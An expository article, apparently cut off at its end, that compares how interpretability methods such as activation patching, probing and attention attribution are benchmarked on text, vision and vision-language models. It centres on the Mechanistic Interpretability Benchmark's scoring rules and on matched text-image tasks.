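# Benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods across text, vision and vision-language models

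## What is compared: three kinds of model and three families of method

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. A benchmark for interpretability methods is a fixed set of models, tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare methods. Such benchmarks exist for language models. Extending them to models that process images is harder, because a method built for text may need rebuilding to work on images, and a good score may then not mean the same thing.

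Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of the field, that researchers developed and tested most current interpretability methods on language models that write one token at a time. The study of "circuits" inside networks, however, began with image classifiers.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models compared are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector from the receiving position with "key" vectors from the source positions, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the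 sources' "value" vectors. The MLP block, a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately.

Neither component overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running total at its position, which researchers call the residual stream. In a simplified form of the notation that Barez and colleagues use, and leaving out normalisation steps, the state after layer $\ell$ is

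$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ holds the input vectors. Because the state is a sum, an experimenter can change one term and watch what follows. The values that any of these parts takes during a run are its activations. All the architectures below have heads, MLP blocks and a residual stream, and the hope for a shared benchmark rests mostly on that fact.

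### Where image information enters

A text decoder is an ordinary language model that takes only text as input. Each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. At the last position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), applies the same architecture to images. It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$ and turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map. An image 224 pixels square with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. The model adds one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and a classification head converts that token's final state into one logit per class.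 Image information enters at the first layer, at every position except the class token's. Each position can attend to all the others, both earlier and later in the sequence. A ViT classifier can't be given a question, so it can count bananas only if it has been trained to count.

OpenAI's CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) classifies an image by encoding it and each candidate caption as single vectors, then choosing the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Image and text interact only in this comparison, so no attention head connects a word to an image patch.

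Vision-language models (VLMs) that write answers usually join an image encoder to a text decoder in one of two common ways. An adapter VLM projects the encoder's outputs into the decoder's vector space and places them in the decoder's token sequence, where they are processed like text tokens (Dai, Lee and colleagues, *NVLM*, 2024). An image can take up much of that sequence. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image split into 14-pixel patches yields 256 tokens. Some models reduce this number. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one image token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

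A cross-attention VLM keeps the image out of the text sequence. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, which began with the Flamingo model, in which an extra attention block after every four layers of the language model takes its queries from the text and its keys and values from the image. The decoder then has no image positions, so an experimenter who wants to alter "the image tokens" has to do it somewhere else. For this reason, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed model-specific code to run the same experiment on four VLM families.

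Even in the adapter design, image features no longer always enter at a single point. Qwen3-VL uses a scheme called DeepStack, which adds them at several deeper decoder layers as well as at the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested which entry determines the answer by recolouring an object in a photograph from red to blue, then giving the edited version to one entry and the original to the other. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the deeper layers received the edit, against 5% when only the input did. In the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, editing only the input changed 65–74% of answers, and editing only the deeper layers changed none. Two models with the same design can therefore need interventions in different places, and a benchmark that used one place for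 both would badly misjudge one of them.

### Counting bananas: activation patching

A single counting task can illustrate all three families of method. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave adapter VLMs either a list of words ("car flower banana...") or a picture of the same objects, and asked how many bananas there were. Suppose the right answer is three, and that a second version of both the list and the picture has a flower in place of one banana, so the answer is two.

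Activation patching uses both versions. The experimenter runs the model on the two-banana input and stores its activations, then runs it on the three-banana input, replacing one activation with the stored one. The standard measurement is the logit difference, the logit of "three" minus the logit of "two". If the swap sharply lowers this difference, the model was using that activation to reach its answer. If the difference doesn't change, that swap had no net effect, though another component may have compensated for it.

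The same measurement works for a ViT with a counting head, as the logit of class 3 minus the logit of class 2. For CLIP, an experimenter would have to invent an equivalent, such as the image's similarity to "three bananas" minus its similarity to "two bananas".

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, did much the same with black dots in Qwen2.5-VL, an adapter VLM. They used 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of dots and recorded how often a patch flipped the answer to the other image's count. Patching all the image tokens had a strong, steady effect before layer 15. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped, while the effect of patching the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. The count apparently moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token in the middle of the network. Patching the question tokens had a negligible effect.

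Running a separate patch for every component of a large model is expensive. Attribution patching approximates the effects with gradients, so that the experimenter can score all components together. Nikankin and colleagues used a version of this to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers propose as sufficient for a task. To check one, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual prompt and computed its faithfulness:

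$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{ablated}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference, measured with only the circuit intact, with every component replaced, and with the full model intact. A value of 1 means the circuit keeps all of the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it keeps none. Nikankin and colleagues took the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8 in each case. These circuits contained an average of 7% of components for the text tasks and 15% for the image tasks. Much of that gap probably arises because they counted a component separately at each position, and images have more positions. Raw circuit size is therefore a poor measure for comparing text and images.

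### Counting bananas: probing

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains on a model's activations. For the bananas, the researcher would collect activations from many pictures with known counts, train the probe to predict the count, and report its accuracy on pictures held back from training. High accuracy means that the count can be recovered from those activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses the count.

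*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied probing and patching to the same counting task in one ViT and found that probes could succeed where patching had no effect, and the reverse. In the middle layers, a probe on the class token predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token had an effect only in the final layers. Probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered little about the total in the middle layers, yet transplanting one such patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from one to two, even though that object was present in both images. By the final layers, probes on the object patches exceeded 90% accuracy, and patching them had no effect.

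This small study used one fine-tuned model, black shapes aligned exactly with the patch grid, and 20 image pairs for the patching. Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. But it is a clear case, and one is enough to establish that information being decodable from a model is different from the model using it.

Che and colleagues point out that a linear probe on synthetic counting images can exceed 99% accuracy before the VLM has processed the input. A probe score from such a dataset is therefore stronger evidence about the pictures than about the model, unless the experimenter also reports a probe's accuracy on the raw input.

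### Counting bananas: attention attribution

Input attribution gives each image patch or text token a score for its contribution to an output. Attention attribution computes those scores from attention weights, alone or combined with gradients or relevance scores. In an adapter VLM, it uses the block of the attention matrix whose rows are text tokens and whose columns are image tokens. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) writes this block as $P[\mathcal{T},\mathcal{V}]$ and treats the weights of a cross-attention layer as the same kind of object. For the banana picture, one would overlay the row for "bananas" or for the last prompt token on the image as a heatmap and check whether the bananas get high scores. For the word list, the columns are words. In a ViT, the natural choice is the class token's row. CLIP has no text-to-image block.

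Attention-based methods have less to analyze in some recent models. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and models such as Mamba have no standard attention.

Attention weights show where a head took information from and in what proportion, but not what the information was or whether later layers used it. Researchers have long argued over whether attention weights explain anything. Barez and colleagues are cautious about input attribution generally, because different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods are also insensitive to the model's parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those methods explain the model.

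### Why one score will not do

Patching tests what the model causally uses and gives a change in logit difference. Probing tests what a classifier can decode and gives an accuracy on held-out data. Attention attribution estimates which inputs mattered and gives a ranking of patches or words. An average of these outputs would have no clear meaning, even if each were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In Huang and Chang's ViT, the final-layer object patches would score near the top for probing and near zero for patching. Both results would be correct, but a benchmark that rewarded agreement between methods would penalize one of them.

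So each family needs its own scale, and methods should be compared within a family. Even within a family, numbers are not always interchangeable, because two papers can both use activation patching and measure different things. Che and colleagues report how often the answer flips, whereas *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* starts from heavily noised image tokens, restores one component at a time, and reports the recovered logit difference.

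### Three things "the method transfers" can mean

People say that a method transfers from text to images when they mean one of three rather different things.

- **It runs.** Someone can implement the method on the new kind of model and get numbers out.
- **It is faithful there.** The numbers describe the new model correctly, as judged by some independent check.
- **It keeps its rank.** Methods that beat their rivals on the old kind of model still beat them on the new one.

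The claim that a method runs on a model is the weakest and by far the easiest to show. A method can run without being faithful to the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study by Grant and colleagues of five models that take images and instructions and output robot actions. In that study, averaging activations across token positions gave high reconstruction quality but destroyed information that the actions depended on, and nothing in the procedure would have raised an error.

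A method's rank is separate from its faithfulness. If every circuit-finding method lost half its faithfulness on images, the ranking could stay the same, but none of the methods would deserve much trust. Two highly faithful methods could also swap ranks because of a trivial difference in faithfulness. Testing rank requires comparing several methods from one family on comparable tasks in each kind of model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark provides such a comparison for language models.

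All three claims concern methods, and they are easy to confuse with claims about findings. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses when a finding about the circuits in one model holds for another. A method can work well even when a finding doesn't transfer. Nikankin and colleagues used the same procedure to find circuits above their faithfulness threshold for both the text and the image versions of their tasks, but on average the two circuits shared only 18% of their components.

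### What researchers had tried by 2025

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) catalogues which methods researchers had applied to which models that combine images and text. It also covers diffusion models, which generate pictures from text. The table gives examples from the survey, in which "causal tracing" means activation patching and its close relatives.

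| Method | Image-text models that do not generate | VLMs that generate text | Text-to-image diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | VSE++, UNITER, LXMERT, ViLT | BLIP, Kosmos-2, Qwen-VL | None listed |
| Causal tracing | CLIP's text encoder | BLIP, LLaVA | Stable Diffusion, SD-XL, DeepFloyd |
| Attention or gradient heatmaps | Gradient heatmaps | Gradient heatmaps, attention viewers | Cross-attention maps |
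| Circuit discovery | Open problem | Open problem | Open problem |

Most of the filled cells show only that a method runs. Different teams chose different models, datasets and tasks, so the catalogue cannot be used to rank the methods, and it supports claims about faithfulness only where an individual study checked for it. Lin and colleagues concluded that the core principles of language-model methods extend to multimodal models without complex modification, but that meaningful insights often require carefully tailored adaptations. They did not cover plain ViT classifiers, although they mention a software tool that offers attention maps and activation patching for these classifiers.

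The bottom row soon went out of date, as Nikankin and colleagues published circuits for three adapter VLMs the same year. Che and colleagues consider complete end-to-end circuits in large VLMs intractable because of the models' size and redundant backup heads, so they identified only the 43 of 784 attention heads that mattered most for counting. These positions are compatible, since a set of components can preserve 80% of a logit difference without fully accounting for the mechanism. Researchers have also applied causal tracing to video models and begun steering the robot-action models by editing their activations.

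The lack of a common benchmark has lasted longer. Lin and colleagues found benchmarks for interpretability methods on language models but none for multimodal models. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed shared benchmarks among the field's open problems, along with fair comparison of methods with different goals.

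## How text benchmarks score circuits and causal variables

Researchers who proposed new circuit-finding methods used to test them on tasks and metrics of their own choosing, which made it hard to tell whether new methods were better than old ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to replace these ad hoc comparisons. MIB covers only language models, but it is the most developed template available, and anyone building a benchmark for images would have to decide which of its parts to keep.

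MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method must find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. In the causal-variable track, it must find where the model's activations encode an intermediate quantity, such as the carried one in a sum. Both tracks check the answer by patching activations. Neither scores probe accuracy or attention heatmaps, so even for text MIB covers only one of the three families of method. It also scores only location. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind score where a circuit is, while explaining what its components do still falls largely to people.

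### Tasks, pairs and test sets

Four tasks appear in both tracks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence like "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom handed a cup to", where the right answer is "Ann". In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits. In multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), the prompt states an object's colour and the model picks that colour from four lettered options, so it needs no outside knowledge. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has the same format but uses grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set. The causal-variable track adds RAVEL, a dataset about the country, continent and language of cities.

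Mueller and colleagues chose the counterfactual inputs for each input in advance, so all methods are compared on the same pairs. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier. MIB uses a model for a task only if its accuracy on that task is at least 75%, since a model that can't do a task has no mechanism for it worth locating.

Each of the four shared tasks has training and validation data, a public test set and a private one. To get a score on the private set, researchers upload their circuits to a leaderboard, and the organisers run the test. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that appear in neither the training set nor the public test set, so a method can't succeed by fitting particular words. IOI has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 in each test set, while MCQA has 110 and 50. An accuracy of 80% on 50 questions has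 a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so small differences between methods on MCQA could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring a circuit at every size

The circuit track uses the same faithfulness ratio as the banana example, written $f(C)$ for a circuit $C$. The patches come from the counterfactual input, so the fully patched model usually has a logit difference (right answer minus other answer) well below zero. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −4 for the fully patched model. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 then has a faithfulness of 0.5, and a circuit with a logit difference of 5.6 has a faithfulness of 1.2.

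A single faithfulness value depends on how large a circuit the researcher chose to keep. MIB avoids the choice by measuring circuits at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's edges, the two metrics are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a flat line at 1, and 0 is best.

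In practice, researchers take measurements at a few circuit sizes and approximate the area, for example with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |

For method A, each term is the width of an interval times the average height of its two ends:

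$$\mathrm{CPR}_A = 0.1\cdot 0.3 + 0.4\cdot 0.75 + 0.5\cdot 0.95 = 0.805$$

$$\mathrm{CMD}_A = 0.1\cdot 0.7 + 0.4\cdot 0.25 + 0.5\cdot 0.05 = 0.195$$

For method B, the same sums give

$$\mathrm{CPR}_B = 0.1\cdot 0.6 + 0.4\cdot 1.15 + 0.5\cdot 1.05 = 1.045$$

$$\mathrm{CMD}_B = 0.1\cdot 0.6 + 0.4\cdot 0.15 + 0.5\cdot 0.05 = 0.145$$

Method A's curve never goes above 1, so its CMD is exactly 1 minus its CPR and adds no information. Method B's circuits overshoot, meaning that their outputs favor the right answer more strongly than the full model's do. This can happen when a circuit omits components that shift the full model's output away from the right answer. Overshoot raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD. In general, CPR plus CMD minus 1 equals twice the area between the curve and 1 where the curve is above 1.

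Method B still scores better on both metrics because its overshoot is mild. If its middle two values were 1.8 and 1.5 instead, its CPR would rise to 1.375, but its CMD would also rise to 0.475, much worse than method A's. CPR is better suited to finding a part of the model that performs the task well, and CMD to explaining what the whole model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

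Submissions contain circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of edges. If the trapezoidal rule is applied to these circuits, the empty circuit and the full model, the 50% circuit gets 40% of the weight, and all the circuits at 10% or below together get 15%. A method therefore gets little credit for finding excellent small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read. Circuits that recover nothing at any of the nine sizes would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random edge scores come close to this, with CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 on MIB's language models.

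### What counts as an edge

Some methods select whole components, some select connections between components, and some select single neurons. MIB puts them on one scale with a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

$N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit, where a "neuron" is any one dimension of a hidden vector. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all of its outgoing edges, and keeping a fraction of its neurons counts as keeping that fraction of the edges. For example, if a component has 40 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps 100 of its 1,000 neurons, the component adds 4 to the count. Dividing the total count by the number of possible edges gives the share $k$.

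This rule penalizes methods that select whole components, because each component they keep uses up much of the budget. But it has an advantage for images, because MIB's nodes are typically whole attention heads and MLP blocks, with no separate copy for each token position. A circuit therefore doesn't grow just because an image takes up 256 positions, though it also doesn't show which positions mattered.

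### Which circuit methods did best

The most direct method is exact edge patching, which swaps one edge at a time and needs a separate model run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates this by multiplying the difference in a component's output between the two inputs by the gradient of the logit difference at the receiving end, which scores all the edges with a single backward pass. Gradients can be inaccurate guides when the model responds nonlinearly, so EAP-IG averages them at several points between the two inputs. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the input vectors step by step from one input to the other, while another, EAP-IG-activations, moves the internal activations.

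*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reprints many of MIB's baseline results. The table gives some of the CPR scores.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA | Llama-3.1, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.98 |
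| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

EAP-IG-inputs is the strongest baseline overall, leading or tying in seven of the eleven combinations of model and task for which Arad and colleagues list CPR. Exact edge patching beats it on GPT-2 but loses to it on both Qwen tasks, even though the other methods approximate exact patching. A likely reason is that exact patching ranks edges by their individual effects, with the rest of the model intact, whereas the score depends on the combined effect of removing thousands of edges at once.

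EAP-IG-inputs has a much narrower lead on CMD, averaging 0.07 over the same eleven combinations, against 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG-activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, added a newer method, RelP, which needs only one backward pass because it treats attention weights, normalisation and the activation function as constants for each input. On Llama-3.1, the largest model in the benchmark, RelP and plain EAP both averaged 0.08, ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 0.10, so the extra computation in EAP-IG did not improve this metric. This average supports only a tie between RelP and plain EAP, although Arora, Wu and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on MIB.

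The choice of replacement activations can matter more than the choice of method. Computing EAP's scores from average activations instead of counterfactual ones worsened its CMD on GPT-2's IOI task from 0.03 to 0.29. MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual patches, which puts scores based on averages at a disadvantage. Still, such a large change is a concern for image benchmarks, where good counterfactuals are harder to make and researchers may be tempted to use averages instead.

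EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for Gemma-2 on IOI. These scores must come from different series of circuits, because CMD can never be less than CPR minus 1 within a single series. Researchers can build two series of circuits from one list of edge scores by keeping either the most positive edges or those with the largest absolute values, including edges that work against the right answer. A method's CPR and CMD in these tables therefore do not describe the same circuits.

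Faithfulness also doesn't rule out a spare mechanism elsewhere in the model that would produce the same behaviour. Arora and colleagues test for this with a second measure, completeness, by ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. Neither of MIB's two circuit metrics measures completeness.

### Scoring a causal variable

The second track starts with a hypothesis about how the model does the task. For 17 + 25, the natural hypothesis is the one children learn: add the units, carry a one if the result exceeds 9, and add the tens. The carry is a variable in this small causal model, and a method has to find it in the network. (The main text of *MIB* gives the condition as a digit sum greater than 10, which would miss 5 + 5. Its appendix has it right.)

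The test is an interchange intervention. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If you work out 17 + 25 by hand but use the carry from 30 + 47, the units digit is still 2, but the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer becomes 32. To do the same inside the network, the experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25 and replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the model now answers 32, the intervention has worked. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such pairs in which the model's output matches the causal model's output.

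This test is stricter than ordinary patching. Swapping the whole hidden vector late in the network would probably make the model answer 77, the sum for the other input. The experimenter needs a part of the vector that carries only this variable.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a part. It looks for a few directions in the activation space, not necessarily matching any single neurons, and swaps only the component of the vector that lies along them:

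$$h \leftarrow h_{b} + WW^{\top}\left(h_{s} - h_{b}\right)$$

Here $h_b$ is the hidden vector for the input being answered, $h_s$ is the vector for the other input, and the columns of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the chosen directions. The part of $h_b$ perpendicular to these directions stays the same. DAS is a supervised method that uses input pairs with known expected answers, adjusting $W$ by gradient descent until the model's answers match those of the causal model.

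IIA depends on the mix of pairs. The carry is 1 in both 17 + 25 and 38 + 44, so taking the carry from the second sum should leave the answer to the first at 42, and an intervention that does nothing would pass. To address this, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, report two accuracies on a small test task, one for pairs in which the variable should change and one for pairs in which it shouldn't. A new benchmark could do the same with almost no extra work. Chang et al. also note that a high IIA supports a hypothesis only on the pairs tested, and doesn't prove that the network implements the causal model exactly.

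### Supervised directions, neurons and sparse autoencoders

MIB compares DAS with methods that first rewrite the hidden vector as a list of features and then learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. The features can be the raw neurons, the principal components of the activations (PCA), or those learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that these features match human concepts better than neurons do. The simplest baseline swaps the full vector.

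The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers and counterfactual sets, with the best layer in brackets. "Option position" is the place of the right answer among the four choices in MCQA.

| Method | Option position, Gemma-2 | Option position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | City's country, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
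| Mask on raw neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Mask on PCA features | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS has a higher layer average than the neuron mask in 13 of the 14 comparisons that Arad and colleagues list for the carry, MCQA and city variables. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma-2. Masks on SAE features score 1 to 12 points lower than masks on raw neurons in all 12 comparisons where both exist, which is disappointing because SAEs take a lot of compute to train.

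Some variables are so easy that they don't separate the methods. In MCQA, swapping the full vector scores 100% on the answer letter at the best layer in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, presumably because the vector holds the finished answer by that layer. The position of the correct option, which the model has to work out before it can give a letter, is a better test.

The SAE result has partly held up. When Chang and colleagues reran the multiple-choice task on Gemma-2, full DAS again came first, with an average accuracy of 0.896 over the two variables. PCA features averaged 0.857, SAE features 0.756 and raw neurons 0.725. SAE features did better than neurons on the answer letter (0.80 against 0.66) but worse on the option position (0.71 against 0.79). The order of the other methods is not stable even on one model and one task, and only the lead of DAS looks reliable.

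Full DAS took much longer to achieve that lead, running for about 510 minutes in the same experiment compared with roughly 15 for each of the masks. Chang and colleagues cut this to 25 minutes by first finding promising layers with a faster comparison of intervention effects and then running DAS on those layers alone. Accuracy fell only to 0.875. MIB doesn't score running time, which Arad and colleagues acknowledge as a gap.

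"Raw neurons" can mean either the activations inside an MLP block, before its final projection, or the block's outputs. Arora and colleagues compared these in Llama-3.1 on subject-verb agreement and found that circuits built from the inner activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs. With RelP, about 200 inner neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with SAE features. A benchmark that uses the block's outputs as its neuron baseline will therefore overstate the advantage of SAEs.

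### What the 2025 shared task improved

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), entrants could submit to the leaderboard at most twice a week, which limited how far they could tune a method to the private test set. Four teams entered ten methods in total. Many of the methods covered only a few combinations of model and task, so they are hard to rank against each other.

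The best-documented gain in the circuit track came from combining methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to remove through training. They started the pruning from EAP-IG-inputs scores to save time. On three model-task combinations in the private test set, the hybrid's CPR averaged 1.83, about 15% higher than the 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs alone. Most of the gain came from GPT-2 on IOI, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43. For Qwen-2.5 on the multiple-choice task, it rose only from 1.15 to 1.19.

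Average CMD was 0.03 for both, so the hybrid's circuits were no closer to matching the full model's behavior, although they performed the task better, often better than the model itself. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't precisely reproduce MIB's public baseline scores, which is a little worrying because the benchmark is meant to make results comparable.

Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected after scoring. They discarded edges whose effect changed sign across resamples of the data, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for strongly positive edges, and used an optimisation program to select the rest. Arad and colleagues describe the CMD results as especially strong, but their tables compare entrants' private-test scores with baseline scores that match MIB's public-test results. Mondorf and colleagues give private-test baselines for three combinations, and this entry shows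 no gain over them. Its CPR was 1.89, 1.71 and 1.04, compared with 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 for EAP-IG-inputs. There may be real gains on the larger models, but the published numbers don't allow a like-for-like check.

In the causal-variable track, a single team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. Its simpler version raised average IIA on Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. It made almost no difference for the carry variable (53 against 54). The more complex version gained 1 to 4 points on multiple choice.

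These large improvements on the city data may not mean that the methods are better at finding what the model contains. A flexible enough nonlinear function can appear to locate almost any variable, including one the model never computes, because the function can learn to compute the variable itself. Probes have the same weakness. Arad and colleagues ask for further controls before treating the higher scores as better explanations. Until those controls exist, a benchmark should probably rank linear and nonlinear methods separately.

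### Where the design assumes text

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to text as a limitation, and it comes from the scoring as well as the datasets. The circuit track compares the logits of two single tokens, the right answer and the counterfactual one. In IOI, for example, every name is one token in all of the models. A similar score could compare the logits of two classes in a ViT classifier, and a VLM can answer a question in one word, but a caption or a set of box coordinates has no single logit to compare. The causal-variable track allows answers of more than one token, but they still have to match the output of the causal model.

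The tasks also rely on templates. In the causal-variable track, each submission includes a script that selects which token positions to edit. Positions such as "the last token" or "the second name" are easy to find in a templated sentence. Finding the right positions is harder in photographs, because an object can cover any number of patches and its location varies from one photograph to the next.

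These benchmarks also rely on counterfactual pairs. Replacing "Ann" with "Tom" changes one token and leaves the sentence the same length, so the activations from the two runs line up position by position. No edit to a photograph changes one thing quite so cleanly. On the verb-agreement task, Arora and colleagues also measured each component's contribution against zero instead of against a counterfactual, and reached the same conclusions about neurons and SAEs. They still used pairs of verb forms to score the result, so this only partly removes the need for pairs.

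Differences in tokenization complicate comparisons even among text models. Llama-3.1 writes 42 as one token, but Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 write a 4 and then a 2. For a pair of sums with answers 42 and 47, the logit difference at the first output token would be informative for Llama-3.1 but zero for the other two, because both answers start with 4. Mueller and colleagues therefore report circuit results for arithmetic only for Llama-3.1. Gemma-2 is included in the causal-variable results for addition, where every baseline, including the full-vector swap, averages between 29% and 33% on the carry. Gemma-2 may handle carrying differently from Llama-3.1, or the test may be poorly suited to a model that writes its answers one digit at a time. The scores can't distinguish these explanations.

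## Writing the same task for text and for images

If a method scores 0.9 on a text task and 0.6 on an unrelated image task, the drop could come from the method, the model or the task. Matched tasks are meant to rule out the task as the cause. Each has a text version and an image version with the same question, information and answer.

Nikankin and colleagues, whose banana-counting task appeared earlier, wrote text and image versions of five tasks and found circuits for each version. The procedure below mostly follows theirs, with additions from benchmarks that compare accuracy on text and images.

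1. Put the same facts in the text and in the image, and leave out anything that gives the answer away.
2. Ask the same question in the same words, with the same set of possible answers, preferably answers that start with different tokens.
3. Use a template, so that a given position holds the same kind of token in every prompt.
4. Check that the model does well above chance on both versions.
5. Take the image away and check that accuracy falls to what the model could get by guessing.

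### Five tasks and three models

| Task | Text version | Image version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of the objects | How many are of one type? |
| Arithmetic | A sum such as "56 + 14" | The sum in black type on white | What is the result? |
| Colour ordering | A sentence listing the colours of four objects | A computer-rendered scene with four objects | What colour is the third from the left? |
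| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | Which sport, instrument or country? |
| Sentiment | A scene description of 20 tokens | A generated picture of the scene | Happy, sad or neutral? |

Nikankin and colleagues ran these on three adapter VLMs, Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma-3 12B. They divided each prompt into data positions (the image, or the text that replaces it), query positions (the question) and the generation position (the last token, where the model produces its answer). The question has the same wording in both versions, so its positions correspond one to one. But no image patch corresponds to a particular word, so at the data positions they compared components by layer and index only.

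They discarded many prompts to fit the template, which required "Consider" plus the name to be exactly five tokens and each colour to be a single token. They dropped scene descriptions shorter than 20 tokens and truncated longer ones. They discarded generated images with the wrong number of objects. When a numerical answer had several digits, they scored only its first token and checked that the counterfactual answer had a different first token.

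As a result, the text and image versions test the same task, but their prompts don't correspond one to one. For Qwen2-VL, the counting task has 1,524 text prompts and 383 image prompts, while factual recall has 416 text prompts and 1,265 image prompts. The prompts also differ between models because their tokenizers differ. For colour ordering, Gemma-3 has 1,865 text prompts and Pixtral has only 472. A benchmark should store prompts as pairs and drop both prompts when either fails, although this makes the dataset smaller and tilts it towards names and colours that happen to tokenize well.

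### How equal is the information?

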